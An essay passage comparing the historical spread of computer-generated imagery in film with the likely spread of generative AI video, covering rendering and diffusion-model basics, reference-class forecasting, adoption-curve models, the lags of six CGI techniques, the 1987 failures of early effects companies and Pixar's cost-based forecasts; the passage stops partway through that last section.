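# The Spread of Computer Graphics as a Guide to the Spread of Generative AI

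## What is being compared, and how adoption is measured

In computer-generated imagery (CGI), a computer calculates pictures from explicit digital models of shapes, materials, lights and movement. Students at the University of Utah were making such pictures in the early 1970s, and Pixar released *Toy Story*, the first feature film made entirely this way, in 1995. CGI is now ordinary in film, television and games. Generative AI makes moving pictures differently. Developers train a model on a large collection of images, video, sound or text, and the model then produces new material of the same kind, usually from a written or visual prompt.

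CGI is a natural starting point for forecasting the diffusion of generative AI, because the two technologies serve the same industries and the pioneers of CGI left dated accounts of how it spread. Diffusion here means the spread of a technology through its possible users over time, not the image-making method called a diffusion model. The computer scientist Hertzmann argues more generally in *When Machines Change Art* that new art-making technologies change art in consistent ways, so photography and film sound also hold lessons for AI art. But a forecast of this sort depends heavily on which events mark the start and end of the period being measured, and forecasters can easily choose those events without noticing.

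### How a CGI shot is made

Work on a CGI shot begins with modelling, which means building each object as geometry in the computer and, for a character, adding the controls that will move it. *The Making of Toy Story* (1996), by Henne, Hickel and two Pixar colleagues, reports 712 controls for the cowboy doll Woody, 212 of them in his face. Layout staff then arrange the models in a set and position a virtual camera. Animators pose the characters by changing the controls over time, and can adjust an arm at one frame and an eyebrow at another.

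Surfaces and lights come next. A shader is a short program that describes how a surface looks, including its colour, shine, scratches and dirt. One window ledge in the film needed more than five layers, from the wood grain up to the grime. Lighting artists place lamps much as a crew would on a live stage, but they can also make a lamp light one object but not its neighbour, or move a shadow without moving the light.

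Rendering turns all this into a finished picture. The review *Generative artificial intelligence* distinguishes two main techniques: rasterisation, which is fast, and ray tracing, which gives better pictures but needs far more computation. Offline rendering may take hours per frame, while games need real-time rendering, which takes a fraction of a second per frame.

Compositing, the last step, combines separately rendered elements or lays them over camera footage. It is therefore central to visual effects (VFX), the imagery that artists add to or alter in live-action film. Porter and Duff (1984), in *Compositing Digital Images*, set out the arithmetic. Besides its red, green and blue values, each pixel has a fourth value for how much of the pixel the element covers. If that value is 0.3, the final pixel is 30% foreground and 70% background. According to fxguide's *Alvy Ray Smith*, the graphics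 researchers Alvy Ray Smith and Ed Catmull had devised this fourth value in 1977, after Catmull complained about having to re-render whole frames.

The scene persists, which matters most for the comparison. If a director wants a lamp moved, an artist moves it and renders again, and the chair beside the lamp keeps its exact shape. Studios can also reuse a set in any number of shots. But somebody has to build everything. Zeng, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *RGBX-Next*, note that realism still depends on very detailed geometry, materials and lighting, at a cost that only large game and film productions can afford.

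### How a generative video model makes one

A generative video model produces video without anyone building a scene for it. Almost all modern text-to-video systems are of one type, which *SQuad* (2026) describes as a latent diffusion transformer trained in two stages.

In the first stage, a network learns to compress video into a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and to reconstruct the video from it. Zeng and colleagues report that in Wan 2.1, a widely used open model, a clip of 81 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels becomes an array of 160 × 90 × 16 × 21. That is about one forty-sixth as many numbers as the original.

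The second stage teaches another network to remove noise. Training takes the latent of a real clip, x₀, and mixes it with random noise, ε, in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

The network takes the mixture, the value of t and a text description as input, and learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the real clip towards the noise. Once the network is trained, a sampler can run the process backwards. It starts from pure noise (t = 1), uses the network to predict the direction, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats until t reaches 0. A decoder then converts the result into frames. According to *Count Once, Carry Through* (2026), the parts of the picture stay consistent because the network relates patches of the video to one another across space and time, and relates each patch to the words of the prompt.

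The network's knowledge of what a chair looks like, or how cloth falls, is stored in patterns it learned from other videos, and there is no list of objects to open and edit. *Count Once, Carry Through*, for example, tries to get the right number of objects into the video. That problem hardly arises in CGI, because an artist who puts three cups in a scene gets three cups. Zeng and colleagues regard this gap in control as the key unresolved issue for generative rendering, even though they judge that generative video is often more realistic than high-end games.

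Their own proposal mixes the two methods. A conventional program renders a simple 3D scene into maps of depth, surface direction, base colour and other properties, and a generative model turns those maps into realistic frames. The user can also blur or drop some maps and let the model fill in what is missing. This seems promising technically, but it makes adoption harder to count because a film made this way belongs in the statistics for both technologies.

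### Forecasting from a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case that their outcomes can serve as a starting forecast. The idea comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished evidence about a particular case, such as a novel's plot or author, from evidence about how similar cases turned out, such as how well novels sell. They found that people rely on evidence about the particular case even when they have little of it. Planners, for example, think through the steps of their own project and underestimate how long it will take, because each possible delay looks unlikely even though at least one is likely to happen. The remedy is to ask how long similar projects usually take. Later writers call this the outside view.

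Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw away what they know about the case. They proposed a correction, which they illustrated with a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. Suppose the publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so they rescale the figure to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and move the estimate to

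4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

A publisher with no skill should predict 4,000. They suggested the procedure as a way to improve practice and said that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

The planning scholar Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a procedure for public works. Planners find a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. Of 172 completed British road schemes, 80% overran their budgets by 32% or less, so a planner willing to accept a one-in-five risk of overspending adds 32% to the estimate. Flyvbjerg also retells Kahneman's story of a team that expected to write a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and that the rest had taken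 seven to ten years. The team continued and finished in eight years.

This method is harder to apply to new technologies than to roads. Kahneman and Tversky called some forecasting problems "essentially unique", such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, and they thought it hard to find a reference class for the time a novel product would take to reach the market. Hertzmann also concedes that a history of art technologies drawn mostly from the successes is open to a charge of selection bias. Kahneman and Tversky suggested a partial solution, which is to forecast a different quantity. For example, the percentage cost overruns of development projects in different fields are comparable even though the costs themselves are not. Much the same seems true of adoption. We can find a reference class for the number of years between a technique's first showing and its first full-length work more easily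 than for the calendar year of the first AI-made feature film, which has no obvious one.

### Milestones and lags

Measuring such intervals requires fixed points, and four of them cover most of what people mean when they say that a technology has "arrived":

- **Demonstration:** the first public showing that a technique works at all.
- **First paid use:** its first appearance in a commercially released production.
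- **First complete work:** the first full-length commercial release made entirely with the technology.
- **Majority use:** the point at which more than half of comparable new productions use it.

An adoption lag is the time between two events, so saying that CGI "took twenty years" is nearly meaningless without naming them. CGI's own pioneers give different starting points. In *A Conversation with Ed Catmull*, published in Communications of the ACM, Catmull, by then Pixar's president, traces his goal of making a computer-animated film to 1974, when he graduated from Utah. That same year, the New York Institute of Technology founded the laboratory where he went to work (NYIT, 2015). Smith, who later founded Pixar with Catmull, counts from early 1975, when the two began working together at the laboratory, and gives 20 years from then to the first digital movie on his web page *PIXAR = "To make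 pictures"*.

These are dates of an ambition and an institution, not milestones in the sense above, since people can hold an ambition for decades before anything works. A stricter analyst might start with paid use. Disney's *Tron* (1982), a live-action film with long computer-generated sequences, is a popular choice, but *Futureworld* (1976) had already reused a piece of animation from Catmull's doctoral work.

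The end point also depends on the definition used. Smith (1998), in *The Stuff of Dreams*, wrote that his group's dream of a wholly computer-generated movie had come true twice, in two dimensions with *The Rescuers Down Under* (1990), whose hand-drawn animation Disney coloured and assembled digitally, and in three dimensions with *Toy Story*. He sensed the "true arrival" of computer graphics as a basic tool of filmmakers only with *Titanic* (1997). *The Rescuers Down Under* does not count as CGI on the definition used here, because its drawings were not made from a digital model of the shapes, but it would be a reasonable end point for someone interested in computers in animation.

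| Start | To *The Rescuers Down Under* (1990) | To *Toy Story* (1995) | To *Titanic* (1997) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catmull's goal (1974) | 16 years | 21 years | 23 years |
| *Futureworld* (1976) | 14 years | 19 years | 21 years |
| *Tron* (1982) | 8 years | 13 years | 15 years |

The longest of these lags for the same technology is almost three times the shortest. Even with *Toy Story* as the agreed end, moving the start from 1974 to 1982 cuts the lag from 21 years to 13. Taking 2022 as the starting year for generative video, purely for illustration, would put its counterpart to *Toy Story* in 2043 or 2035, depending on which lag is used. A sensible rule is to measure both technologies between the same milestones, so that a lag from first paid use in CGI is used only to predict a lag from first paid use in generative AI.

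Measuring majority use requires deciding which productions to compare and how much CGI a production must contain to count. "Comparable productions" could mean all films, wide releases or only animated features. Including dramas whose only CGI is a digitally repaired sky could make the majority date years earlier.

### Curves of adoption

The first three milestones are single events and reveal little about how quickly everyone else follows. *Digital Movies* (2019), a chart on Smith's website, lists *Antz* in 1998 and *Ice Age* in 2002 as the later computer-animated features from rival studios, which is some evidence on pace but not much. For the spread itself, forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve to the share of users or productions, s, that have adopted by time t. The logistic curve is the simplest:

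s/(1 − s) = exp(k(t − t₀))

The left side is the odds of adoption, meaning adopters divided by non-adopters. The odds grow by a factor of e^k every year. They are even at t₀, the date when the share of adopters reaches one half, and k sets the steepness of the curve. The odds are 1/9 at 10% adoption and 9 at 90%, an 81-fold increase, so the main phase of adoption, from 10% to 90%, takes ln(81)/k, or about 4.4/k. If k is 0.44 per year, this phase lasts about ten years, and halving k doubles this to twenty.

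Early data give only a rough estimate of the 10-to-90 time. Suppose 10% of new productions use a technique in one year and 20% do three years later. The odds have risen from 1/9 to 1/4, which implies k = 0.27 and a 10-to-90 time of about 16 years. If the second survey had found 25% instead, the estimate would be 12 years. The formula also assumes that everyone adopts eventually. A technique with a natural ceiling at, say, 40% of productions will never reach majority use, but its first years can look the same as those of a technique that everyone eventually adopts.

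The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, says more about why people adopt. Let F be the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. Then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The term 1 − F is the fraction of adopters still to come, and p + qF is the rate at which they adopt. The coefficient of innovation, p, covers adoption that does not depend on what others have done, as when a studio reads about a tool and tries it. The coefficient of imitation, q, multiplies F, so it covers adoption that grows with the number of existing users, as when a studio copies a rival's hit or hires its trained staff. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, remaining studios adopt at 1% a year at the start and at 21% a year once half have adopted, and new adoptions peak after nine years. If p is zero, the equation reduces to the logistic curve with k = q, but the model then does not explain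 the first adoption.

Neither equation includes the price of computing or the quality of the pictures. If those change quickly, k or q will not stay constant, and a curve fitted to one decade may fit the next poorly. The Bass model also counts only first adoptions, so a studio that tries a tool once and abandons it still counts as an adopter.

### One history with many lags in it

CGI offers many intervals to measure, covering effects in live action, animated features, television and games, with several milestones within each. Together they are closer to one case than to a reference class of a dozen or more. Everyone was waiting for the same computers to become cheap, and Smith's rule of thumb that everything good about computers improves tenfold every five years applied to a games studio as much as to Pixar. People also moved between the projects; *Digital Movies* traces a single line of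 researchers from Utah through the New York laboratory and Lucasfilm to Pixar. Some of the intervals also overlap, since the 21 years from 1974 to 1995 include all 13 years from 1982 to 1995.

Statistics gives a rough idea of how much information this loses. If n measurements have an average correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much information about the typical value as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten lags with an average correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.8 independent lags, and adding more at that correlation would never raise the figure above two. Nobody has measured the correlation for CGI, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but the contrast with Flyvbjerg's 172 roads is clear.

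Relying on one history weakens the range of a forecast most. One history can suggest a central figure, but it gives very little information about how far other technologies depart from it, and people judge that spread badly on their own. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people give ranges meant to contain the true answer 98% of the time, the answer typically falls outside in more than 25% of cases.

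Dependent lags can still help identify causes. If television took up CGI faster than film did in the same years, with the same machines on sale, then the price of the machines alone cannot explain the difference, and something about the work or the buyers must have contributed. Estimating how much lags vary requires cases with different machines and people, such as the arrival of sound, colour and digital projection in cinemas.

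## From first demonstration to routine use in live-action film

We can measure adoption in live-action film at two scales. One is how long individual techniques took to go from invention, to first use in a production, to everyday use. The other is how long CGI as a whole took to spread. Film-makers first paid for it in the 1970s but mostly did without it until the 1990s.

### Six techniques

The table below uses the publication date as a stand-in for the first demonstration, and counts short films and television commercials as paid use. "Routine" means standard in film work that uses CGI at all. Nobody seems to have counted how many productions used each technique, so the routine dates are estimates from practitioners' accounts and could easily be off by five years.

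| Technique | Published | First paid use | Years to paid use | Routine | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture mapping | 1974 | 1982, *Star Trek II* | 8 | about 1990 | Memory |
| Particle systems | 1983 | 1982, *Star Trek II* | −1 | mid-1990s | Suited only things that glow |
| Digital compositing | 1984 | 1976, *Futureworld* | −8 | mid-1990s | Costly equipment |
| Subdivision surfaces | 1978 | 1997, *Geri's Game* | 19 | 2000s | Missing tools |
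| Path tracing | 1986 | 1998, *Bunny* | 12 | about 2016 | Memory and noise |
| Performance capture | 1983 | 1985, *Brilliance* | 2 | 2010s | Faces |

The median lag from publication is five years to paid use and roughly twenty years to routine use. The lags vary widely, and the reasons for them differ from row to row.

Particle systems have a negative lag because the film came before the paper. A particle system draws fire or dust as a cloud of short-lived points, since such things have no firm surface to model. Reeves, in *Particle Systems*, sets out five steps that the program repeats for every frame: create new particles, give each a position, speed, colour and lifetime, delete the expired ones, move the rest, and draw them. The artist controls the cloud through averages. The number of new particles in a frame, for instance, is

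N = mean + r × variation

where r is a random number between −1 and 1, so a mean of 100 and a variation of 20 give between 80 and 120. Reeves worked at Lucasfilm and used the method for a wall of fire in *Star Trek II*, building it from rings of small explosions that spread across a planet. He also lists earlier uses of particles, including exploding spaceships in video games and galaxies for the television series *Cosmos*, so even 1982 is late for the basic idea. His program treated each particle as a tiny lamp that added light to the picture. He therefore had no need to calculate shadows or to work out which particle hid another, but clouds and water do not behave like lamps, and he left them for later research.

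Digital compositing also reached the screen before its best-known paper. Porter and Duff published their arithmetic in 1984, but Shinyverse's *A Brief, Early History of Computer Graphics in Film* records that a team at Information International Inc. (Triple-I) had already combined images digitally for *Futureworld*. *Digital Scene Simulation* (Demos, Brown and Weinberg, 1984), written by staff at the effects company Digital Productions, reports that the company could merge a minute of blue-screen footage in six hours, compared with two weeks on a mechanical printer, which needed 15 separate films for one composite. The staff were promoting their company, but even a quarter of that speed-up would have been worth having. The obstacle was the equipment. One frame of 35 mm film came to 45 megabytes, and Digital Productions moved its frames through a custom-built link to a supercomputer. According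 to the website History of CG, when the company failed in 1987, its film scanner and printer sat in a warehouse until Gary Demos, one of the founders, set them up again for another firm in 1991. Some of the delay therefore came from a bankruptcy and had little to do with the technique itself.

Texture mapping wraps a flat picture around a digital object, so artists don't have to model every wrinkle. Catmull introduced it in his 1974 thesis, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Computer Effects*, called the planet sequence in *Star Trek II* a showcase for it. The pictures took up memory, which cost about $500,000 per gigabyte in mid-1985, according to Pharr (2018) in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, so storing a 4-megabyte picture, enough to fill one of Digital Productions' screens, cost about $2,000. Reyes, a rendering algorithm published in 1987, eased the problem because it needed only a small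 part of the scene in memory at any time. Pharr reports that nearly everyone in film used it from the late 1980s until a few years after 2000.

Reyes also helps explain why path tracing took so long to come into routine use. Path tracing follows rays of light backwards from the camera into the scene. Where a ray hits a surface, the program calculates the light arriving there from the lamps, then sends a new ray in a random direction to collect light that has bounced off other surfaces. Averaging many such paths for each pixel gives soft shadows and reflected colour without special tricks, but the randomness leaves visible noise. *The Path to Path-Traced Movies* (Christensen and Jarosz, 2016) explains that the error falls with the square root of the number of paths, so halving the noise takes four times as many paths.

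Pharr compares two early pictures. In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Kajiya, who introduced path tracing to graphics, needed 7 hours to render a simple scene of 256 by 256 pixels. Two years later Reyes rendered a far more detailed scene, with 12 times as many pixels, in about six and a half hours. Path tracing also needs the whole scene in memory at once. For both reasons, a studio making a feature in the 1980s could hardly have chosen path tracing.

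By 2005 a gigabyte of memory cost less than $200, and researchers had found better ways to choose paths and faster ways to trace them. *Bunny*, a short film by Blue Sky Studios, had used path tracing in 1998, and *Monster House* (2006) was the first feature made with it. Most of the industry still waited, because programs that could remove the remaining noise without blurring the picture arrived only in the following years. Studios had also built their production systems around Reyes, and programmers kept adding some of the benefits of ray tracing to it, which delayed the switch. Disney and Weta Digital switched to path tracing in 2014, and Pixar in 2016. Christensen and Jarosz report that most studios had to spend heavily on computers to switch, but saved more in staff time than the computers cost.

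Cheap memory would have done much less for subdivision surfaces. The method starts with a rough cage of flat faces and repeatedly splits and averages it until it becomes smooth. In the version that Catmull and Jim Clark published in 1978, each round puts a new point f at the centre of every face, and then a new point on every edge:

new edge point = (v + e + f₁ + f₂) / 4

Here v and e are the ends of the edge, and f₁ and f₂ are the new points of the faces on either side. Each old corner v, where n edges meet, then moves to

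((n − 2)/n)v + (1/n²)Σe + (1/n²)Σf

with the sums running over the far ends of those edges and the new points of the surrounding faces. The rules work on a cage of any shape, including a head with ears or a hand with five fingers.

The rival method, NURBS, can make only surfaces equivalent to a sheet, a tube or a ring, so modellers had to stitch a face together from patches. DeRose, Kass and Truong recall in *Subdivision Surfaces in Character Animation* that hiding the seams in Woody's face for *Toy Story* took considerable manual effort. NURBS stayed in use because commercial software already included them, along with tools built up over years. Before Pixar could use subdivision for the old man in *Geri's Game*, DeRose and colleagues had to invent replacements for some of those tools. To make edges that were fairly sharp but not razor-sharp, they applied sharp-edge rules for a few rounds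 of subdivision and smooth ones afterwards. They also developed fast collision tests for clothing and a way to apply surface textures. Once these tools existed, adoption was quick. DeRose says in *Meet Geri* that Pixar had planned to move the technology gradually into the rest of the company, but that it "moved much faster than that". By a stricter count, paid use began earlier, since a few animation systems had used subdivision since the mid-1980s to add detail to polygon models.

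Performance capture, which records an actor's movements and applies them to a digital character, has the least certain dates in the table because it has no single founding paper. The table starts with the Graphical Marionette, a system that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed in 1983, and lists Robert Abel's television commercial *Brilliance* as the first paid use. Faces proved harder to capture than bodies. Neishaw Ali, head of the effects company Spin VFX, says in McGowan's *Across VFX Generations* (2024) that *Avatar* (2009) recorded subtle facial expressions and that its methods have since become integral to film-making. This is one executive's judgement, but a gap of decades between capturing body movement and capturing a convincing face fits what other people in the industry said at the time.

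### Techniques that film-makers never adopted

The lags are biased because the table includes only techniques that succeeded. It omits Metropolis sampling, for example, a relative of path tracing that finds a difficult route for light, such as through a door standing slightly ajar, and then explores similar routes. Eric Veach and Leonidas Guibas brought it to computer graphics in 1997. Nineteen years later, Christensen and Jarosz reported that film productions had still not used it, because pixels could suddenly change colour when the program found an important new route, which would cause visible flicker between frames.

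Statisticians call such a case censored, because we know only that its lag exceeds 19 years. Adding it to the six lags to paid use raises the median from five years to eight. If researchers had produced one unused technique of that age for every adopted one, the median would be at least 19 years. If unused techniques outnumbered adopted ones, the typical technique would have no adoption date. This is probably the realistic case, since graphics researchers publish far more methods than studios use. The table can therefore help estimate when a technique will succeed, assuming it does, but is little help in predicting whether it will.

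A bias in the other direction makes adoption look slower than it was. People write histories of path tracing partly because it took thirty years to reach routine use, while a tool that every studio installed within eighteen months rarely gets a survey article. Christensen and Jarosz believed that the gap between research and film use was shrinking because studios had come to simulate the physics of light, as academics do, but they did not measure the gap.

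### From *Futureworld* to *The Last Starfighter*

The record for live-action film as a whole starts with the same small group. John Whitney Jr. and Gary Demos led the Triple-I work on *Futureworld*, in which characters materialise over a background. For the next few years film-makers mostly used CGI to show computer displays, such as the attack plan in *Star Wars* (1977) and a landing display in *Alien* (1979). The *Star Trek II* sequence of 1982, which Smith says in *Genesis Demo* that he storyboarded and directed, was much more ambitious. But it lasted only one minute, and the story presented it as a computer simulation, so it didn't have to pass for a real planet.

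*Tron*, released the same year, contained about 20 minutes of CGI by the Los Angeles Times' count. Four companies shared the work, and some frames took up to an hour to compute. The film did badly, and Shinyverse's history concludes that this, along with production delays, probably slowed the growth of the whole CGI business. The film's failure was weak evidence against CGI, because the Los Angeles Times blamed a muddled story, but producers had no other film with that much CGI to judge from.

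Whitney and Demos left Triple-I before production of *Tron* began there and founded Digital Productions. Their first large job was *The Last Starfighter* (1984), for which they made digital spaceships instead of the usual models. In *The Last Starfighter (preview)*, the company told the graphics conference SIGGRAPH that it had made about 25 minutes of footage in 230 scenes. According to History of CG's *The Last Starfighter*, the company's programmers also scanned filmed explosions and placed them on flat squares inside the digital scenes.

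Youngblood visited the company during production and reported in *The Digital Art* that each frame took an average of 100 seconds to compute. Twenty-five minutes of footage is 36,000 frames, so computing each frame once would have taken about 42 days of continuous running, not counting tests or mistakes. History of CG's *Digital Productions* values the animation at $4.5 million, or $3,000 per second. By comparison, according to Filmsite's *Special Effects (F/X)*, a video-game sequence that Atari made for *Superman III* (1983) cost $125,000 and took three and a half months.

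Looking back in 1991, the Los Angeles Times found the film's cuts between the actors and the "sterile, angular" computer scenes jarring. Digital Productions originally planned 45 minutes of simulation.

### Three companies that closed in 1987

Digital Productions is the clearest case of a company that invested in CGI too early. Whitney and Demos believed that realism required very detailed scenes, which in turn required a supercomputer. They leased a Cray-1 for $180,000 a month, needed about $1 million of other equipment to communicate with it, and later moved to the faster Cray X-MP. The company used two VAXes, which were much smaller machines, to feed data to the Cray. Youngblood noted that Lucasfilm's graphics team did all its computing on a single VAX.

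Whitney expected CGI to cost about $2,000 a second, or $10.8 million for a 90-minute film, which was close to the $10 million that Youngblood gave as the average Hollywood budget. At the $3,000 a second that CGI cost for *The Last Starfighter*, the same film would have cost $16.2 million. The company planned to make entirely simulated features within three years.

The estimate also assumed that the computer would be kept busy. A former employee quoted by History of CG remembered electricity bills of $12,000 a month and support costs of $50,000, and compared the Cray to a 747 that loses money whenever it is not flying full. Demos and colleagues wrote that a Cray-1 could produce four minutes of film a month. With those running costs added to the lease, the computer alone cost about $1,000 per finished second when fully booked. At half that output it cost $2,000, which was Whitney's entire estimate,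 leaving nothing to pay the artists. The new X-MP was supposed to solve this by tripling production to 144 minutes a year, the length of two features, but nobody ordered that much film.

The founders knew that computing speed was only part of the problem. Demos told Youngblood that storytelling was impossible as long as animators had to specify every movement. He wanted to type a command such as "A man walking down the street bouncing a ball" and have the program work out the rest, which is close to how people now prompt a video model. Demos and colleagues expected directors to have such a tool "within several years". In February 1986, de Atley of the Associated Press reported in *No. 1 computer used to make videos* that a staff of 80 was producing commercials, company logos and scenes for films. Whitney told him that a lifelike face was not yet possible.

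Commercials did pay well, at up to $4,000 a second according to Time's *Computers Artistry on a Glowing Screen*. They also attracted Omnibus Computer Graphics, a Toronto company whose president, John Pennie, wanted to dominate the industry. In 1986 Omnibus bought Digital Productions for shares valued at $12 million, and then Robert Abel & Associates, which had worked on *Tron* as well as commercials, for $7.3 million. Ohio State University's *Omnibus Computer Graphics* reports that Pennie had predicted income of more than $55 million a year. Even at the top price for commercials, that would have required 229 minutes of finished animation a year, or about nine times the CGI in *The Last Starfighter*.

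Omnibus borrowed heavily for the purchases, and its debts reached about $30 million. Dave Sieg, an insider quoted by Ohio State University, recalled managers talking about economies of scale while the company had three sales forces, three production crews and three sets of hardware and software that were never likely to work together. He also said that the makers of the next *Star Trek* film liked Omnibus's test shots but withheld the contract because they feared it would go under. Omnibus defaulted in March 1987 and was bankrupt within a couple of months. All three businesses closed that year, and almost 150 people lost their jobs.

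Borrowing and a bad merger seem to have caused Digital Productions' collapse more directly than being early did. Its supercomputer clearly made it fragile, but the company was still winning work when its corporate backers, who were in trouble themselves, accepted the takeover. Effects companies also failed after CGI had become normal. *Special Effects Firm Boss Film Closes Its Doors*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that when Boss Film closed in 1997, its managers blamed animators' salaries and the cost of maintaining their computers. Being early probably did most harm by leaving no margin for error, since customers were few and each machine cost millions and would soon be obsolete. Pixar's founders avoided this problem by calculating when a feature would become affordable and waiting until then.

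Investors in 1986 could have been right about the industry and still lost everything, but many of the skills survived. Ohio State University's *CG Production Companies* lists new firms that took on much of the talent, including Rhythm & Hues and Metrolight. Two former Omnibus employees bought the company's software and developed it into Houdini, which effects artists still use.

### The film that changed producers' minds

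While Digital Productions was trying to sell minutes of computer-generated footage, the Lucasfilm group that became Pixar animated a character for *Young Sherlock Holmes* (1985), a knight who leaps out of a stained-glass window. McVey estimates in *Visual Effects 3* that the knight is on screen for about half a minute. The film's other effects used conventional methods. Industrial Light & Magic (ILM), Lucasfilm's effects company, followed with a tentacle of living seawater in *The Abyss* (1989) and a liquid-metal robot in *Terminator 2* (1991).

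These subjects were sensible choices because, as McVey points out, audiences had no real glass knight or water creature to compare with the computer's version. The shiny, slightly artificial look of early CGI was a handicap for a spaceship that had to share a film with real actors and sets, but it suited liquid metal quite well. The successes of 1985 to 1991 therefore showed that CGI could produce things no model-maker could build, but they were weaker evidence that it could replace models in ordinary effects work.

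*Jurassic Park* (1993) settled that question for most producers. Its dinosaurs had convincing skin and weight, and they moved like living animals in daylight beside human actors. Rob Bredow, a senior executive at ILM, told McGowan that the film "changed everything about the way visual effects were created", and that most effects work moved from models and optical methods to digital ones over the next several years. Several other veterans McGowan interviewed also named it as a landmark. They were looking back three decades later, and people who work in CGI have reason to like a story with a heroic turning point. Still, no other film on the list has comparable support, and *Tron* and *The Last Starfighter* had contained 20 and 25 minutes of CGI without changing the industry in this way. The amount of CGI evidently mattered less than whether it looked real.

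Cheaper machines arrived at almost the same time as *Jurassic Park*, so it is hard to give the film all the credit. If it had appeared in 1985, other studios could not have copied it. An interviewee in American Cinematographer (1992) judged a current system more powerful overall than the $15 million Cray X-MP used for an effects film nearly ten years earlier, at a fraction of the price. ILM had used Silicon Graphics workstations since 1987, and by 1991 the basic model of one of them sold for less than $10,000, according to Ohio State University.

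Common equipment also made the work easier to share. *Independence Day* (1996) had too many effects shots for one company, so, according to McVey, the producers divided the rush work among several firms, which leased their workstations in bulk and used the same software. Nine years earlier, Omnibus had failed to get three companies to work together under one owner.

*Titanic* (1997), the film in which Smith sensed the "true arrival" of computer graphics, used CGI for ocean water and distant passengers in a historical romance. By then filmmakers were using CGI even in stories without computers, spaceships or monsters. Bredow's "several years" would mean that CGI reached most effects work at around the same date, some twenty years after *Futureworld*. Most of the change seems to have come in the last four or five of those years. An analyst in 1992 would have had sixteen years of history to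 study, but for nearly all of that time studios had used CGI only for a few special shots.

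## Forecasts based on the falling cost of computing

Studios adopted CGI unevenly, but the cost of computing fell fairly steadily throughout. Pixar's founders used that trend to estimate when they could afford to make a feature. In the mid-1980s they concluded that they would have to wait five years, and by the end of that time they were planning *Toy Story* with Disney. The forecast looks impressive, but almost everything known about it comes from later recollections.

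### Calculating a wait

Moore's law is usually stated as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every 18 months. Smith's version, "ten times in five years", describes almost the same pace, a factor of about 1.58 a year. He prefers the bigger step because, as he explains in *How Pixar Used Moore's Law to Predict the Future* (2013), a tenfold change usually calls for new ways of thinking.

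Suppose a job needs computers G times better than today's, and computers improve by a factor of r each year. After T years they are r^T times better, so the job becomes possible when r^T = G. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the waiting time:

T = log(G) / log(r)

At Smith's rate, the formula simplifies to five years multiplied by the base-10 logarithm of G. A doubling takes 1.5 years, a tenfold gain takes five and a hundredfold gain takes ten. The general formula works for anything that improves at a steady rate, including the price of running an AI model if that price falls steadily.

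An error in G changes the forecast little. A studio that needs twice as much computing as it thought will reach its goal 1.5 years later than forecast. An error in the pace matters more because it changes the whole wait in proportion. A 10,000-fold gap takes 20 years to close at Smith's rate of a tenfold gain every five years, but 32 years if each tenfold gain takes eight.

Waiting can even get a job finished sooner. Suppose the computers a studio can afford today would take ten years to render its film. If the studio waits five years and spends the same money on machines ten times as fast, rendering takes one year and the film is done in six. A studio that buys only once finishes soonest if it waits 3.3 years, which gets the film done after 5.5.

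These forecasts depend on the rule being right. In 1998 Smith tested it on the first full-colour graphics card his group had used, which some 20 years earlier had cost about $1 million in 1998 dollars. The rule implies that the price should have fallen 10,000-fold, to $100, and he judged that "right on". A single product that he picked himself is weak evidence, though a fall that large is unlikely to match the rule by luck.

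Forecasts of when the trend would end have been less accurate. In the 1960s, Gordon Moore originally expected his law to hold for a decade. In 1998, Smith reported that chip designers expected it to hold for another 10 to 15 years. By 2013, when those years had passed, Smith thought that computers would almost certainly improve another thousandfold.

### From ten years to five

Catmull's first forecast was a guess. He told Communications of the ACM that in 1974 he expected a computer-animated film to take ten years, and that he was "off by a factor of two". In Sydney Business Insights' *Seeing in colour with Alvy Ray Smith*, a 2019 interview, Smith likewise says that the group had no idea it would take 20 years.

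By the late 1970s, Lance Williams, a colleague of Catmull and Smith at the New York laboratory, had proposed a film about a robot. Catmull and Smith roughly estimated the computing it would need, which Smith recalls as billions of dollars and years of work.

The artist Ed Emshwiller arrived with a grant and wanted to make a 90-minute film in about six months. Smith recalled to Spicer (2010), in *Oral History of Alvy Ray Smith*, that everybody laughed and told Emshwiller he would be lucky to get a minute and a half. At Smith's rate, falling computing costs would have closed that 60-fold gap in about nine years if computing had been the only obstacle.

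Accounts differ on whether anyone used the "billions" estimate to predict when a film could be made. Low End Mac's *CGI Story* credits Catmull with forecasting that a film of 130,000 frames, which would have cost billions at the time, would cost only $15 million by 1992, about what Disney usually spent on an animated feature. Smith denies that they predicted the date of *Toy Story* this way. He writes that he would like to claim it, but that they did not yet know enough about the details of film-making.

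Smith is more believable here because he is turning down credit for his own group. Low End Mac cites a book for several quotations but gives no source for the estimate. Catmull mentions only the ten-year guess in his own interview. The 1992 date is also easy to produce after the fact. At Smith's rate, the cost takes about 11 years to fall from $2 billion to $15 million, and about 14 years to fall there from $9 billion. Counting from 1978, a starting cost of "billions" therefore gives a date between 1989 and 1992, whether or not anybody did the calculation at the time.

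The next estimate came from Catmull's group at Lucasfilm in the early 1980s, when rival companies were acquiring Cray supercomputers. The group concluded that a whole film would need the computing power of 100 Cray-1s. Catmull says this stopped them from being jealous of anyone who had one.

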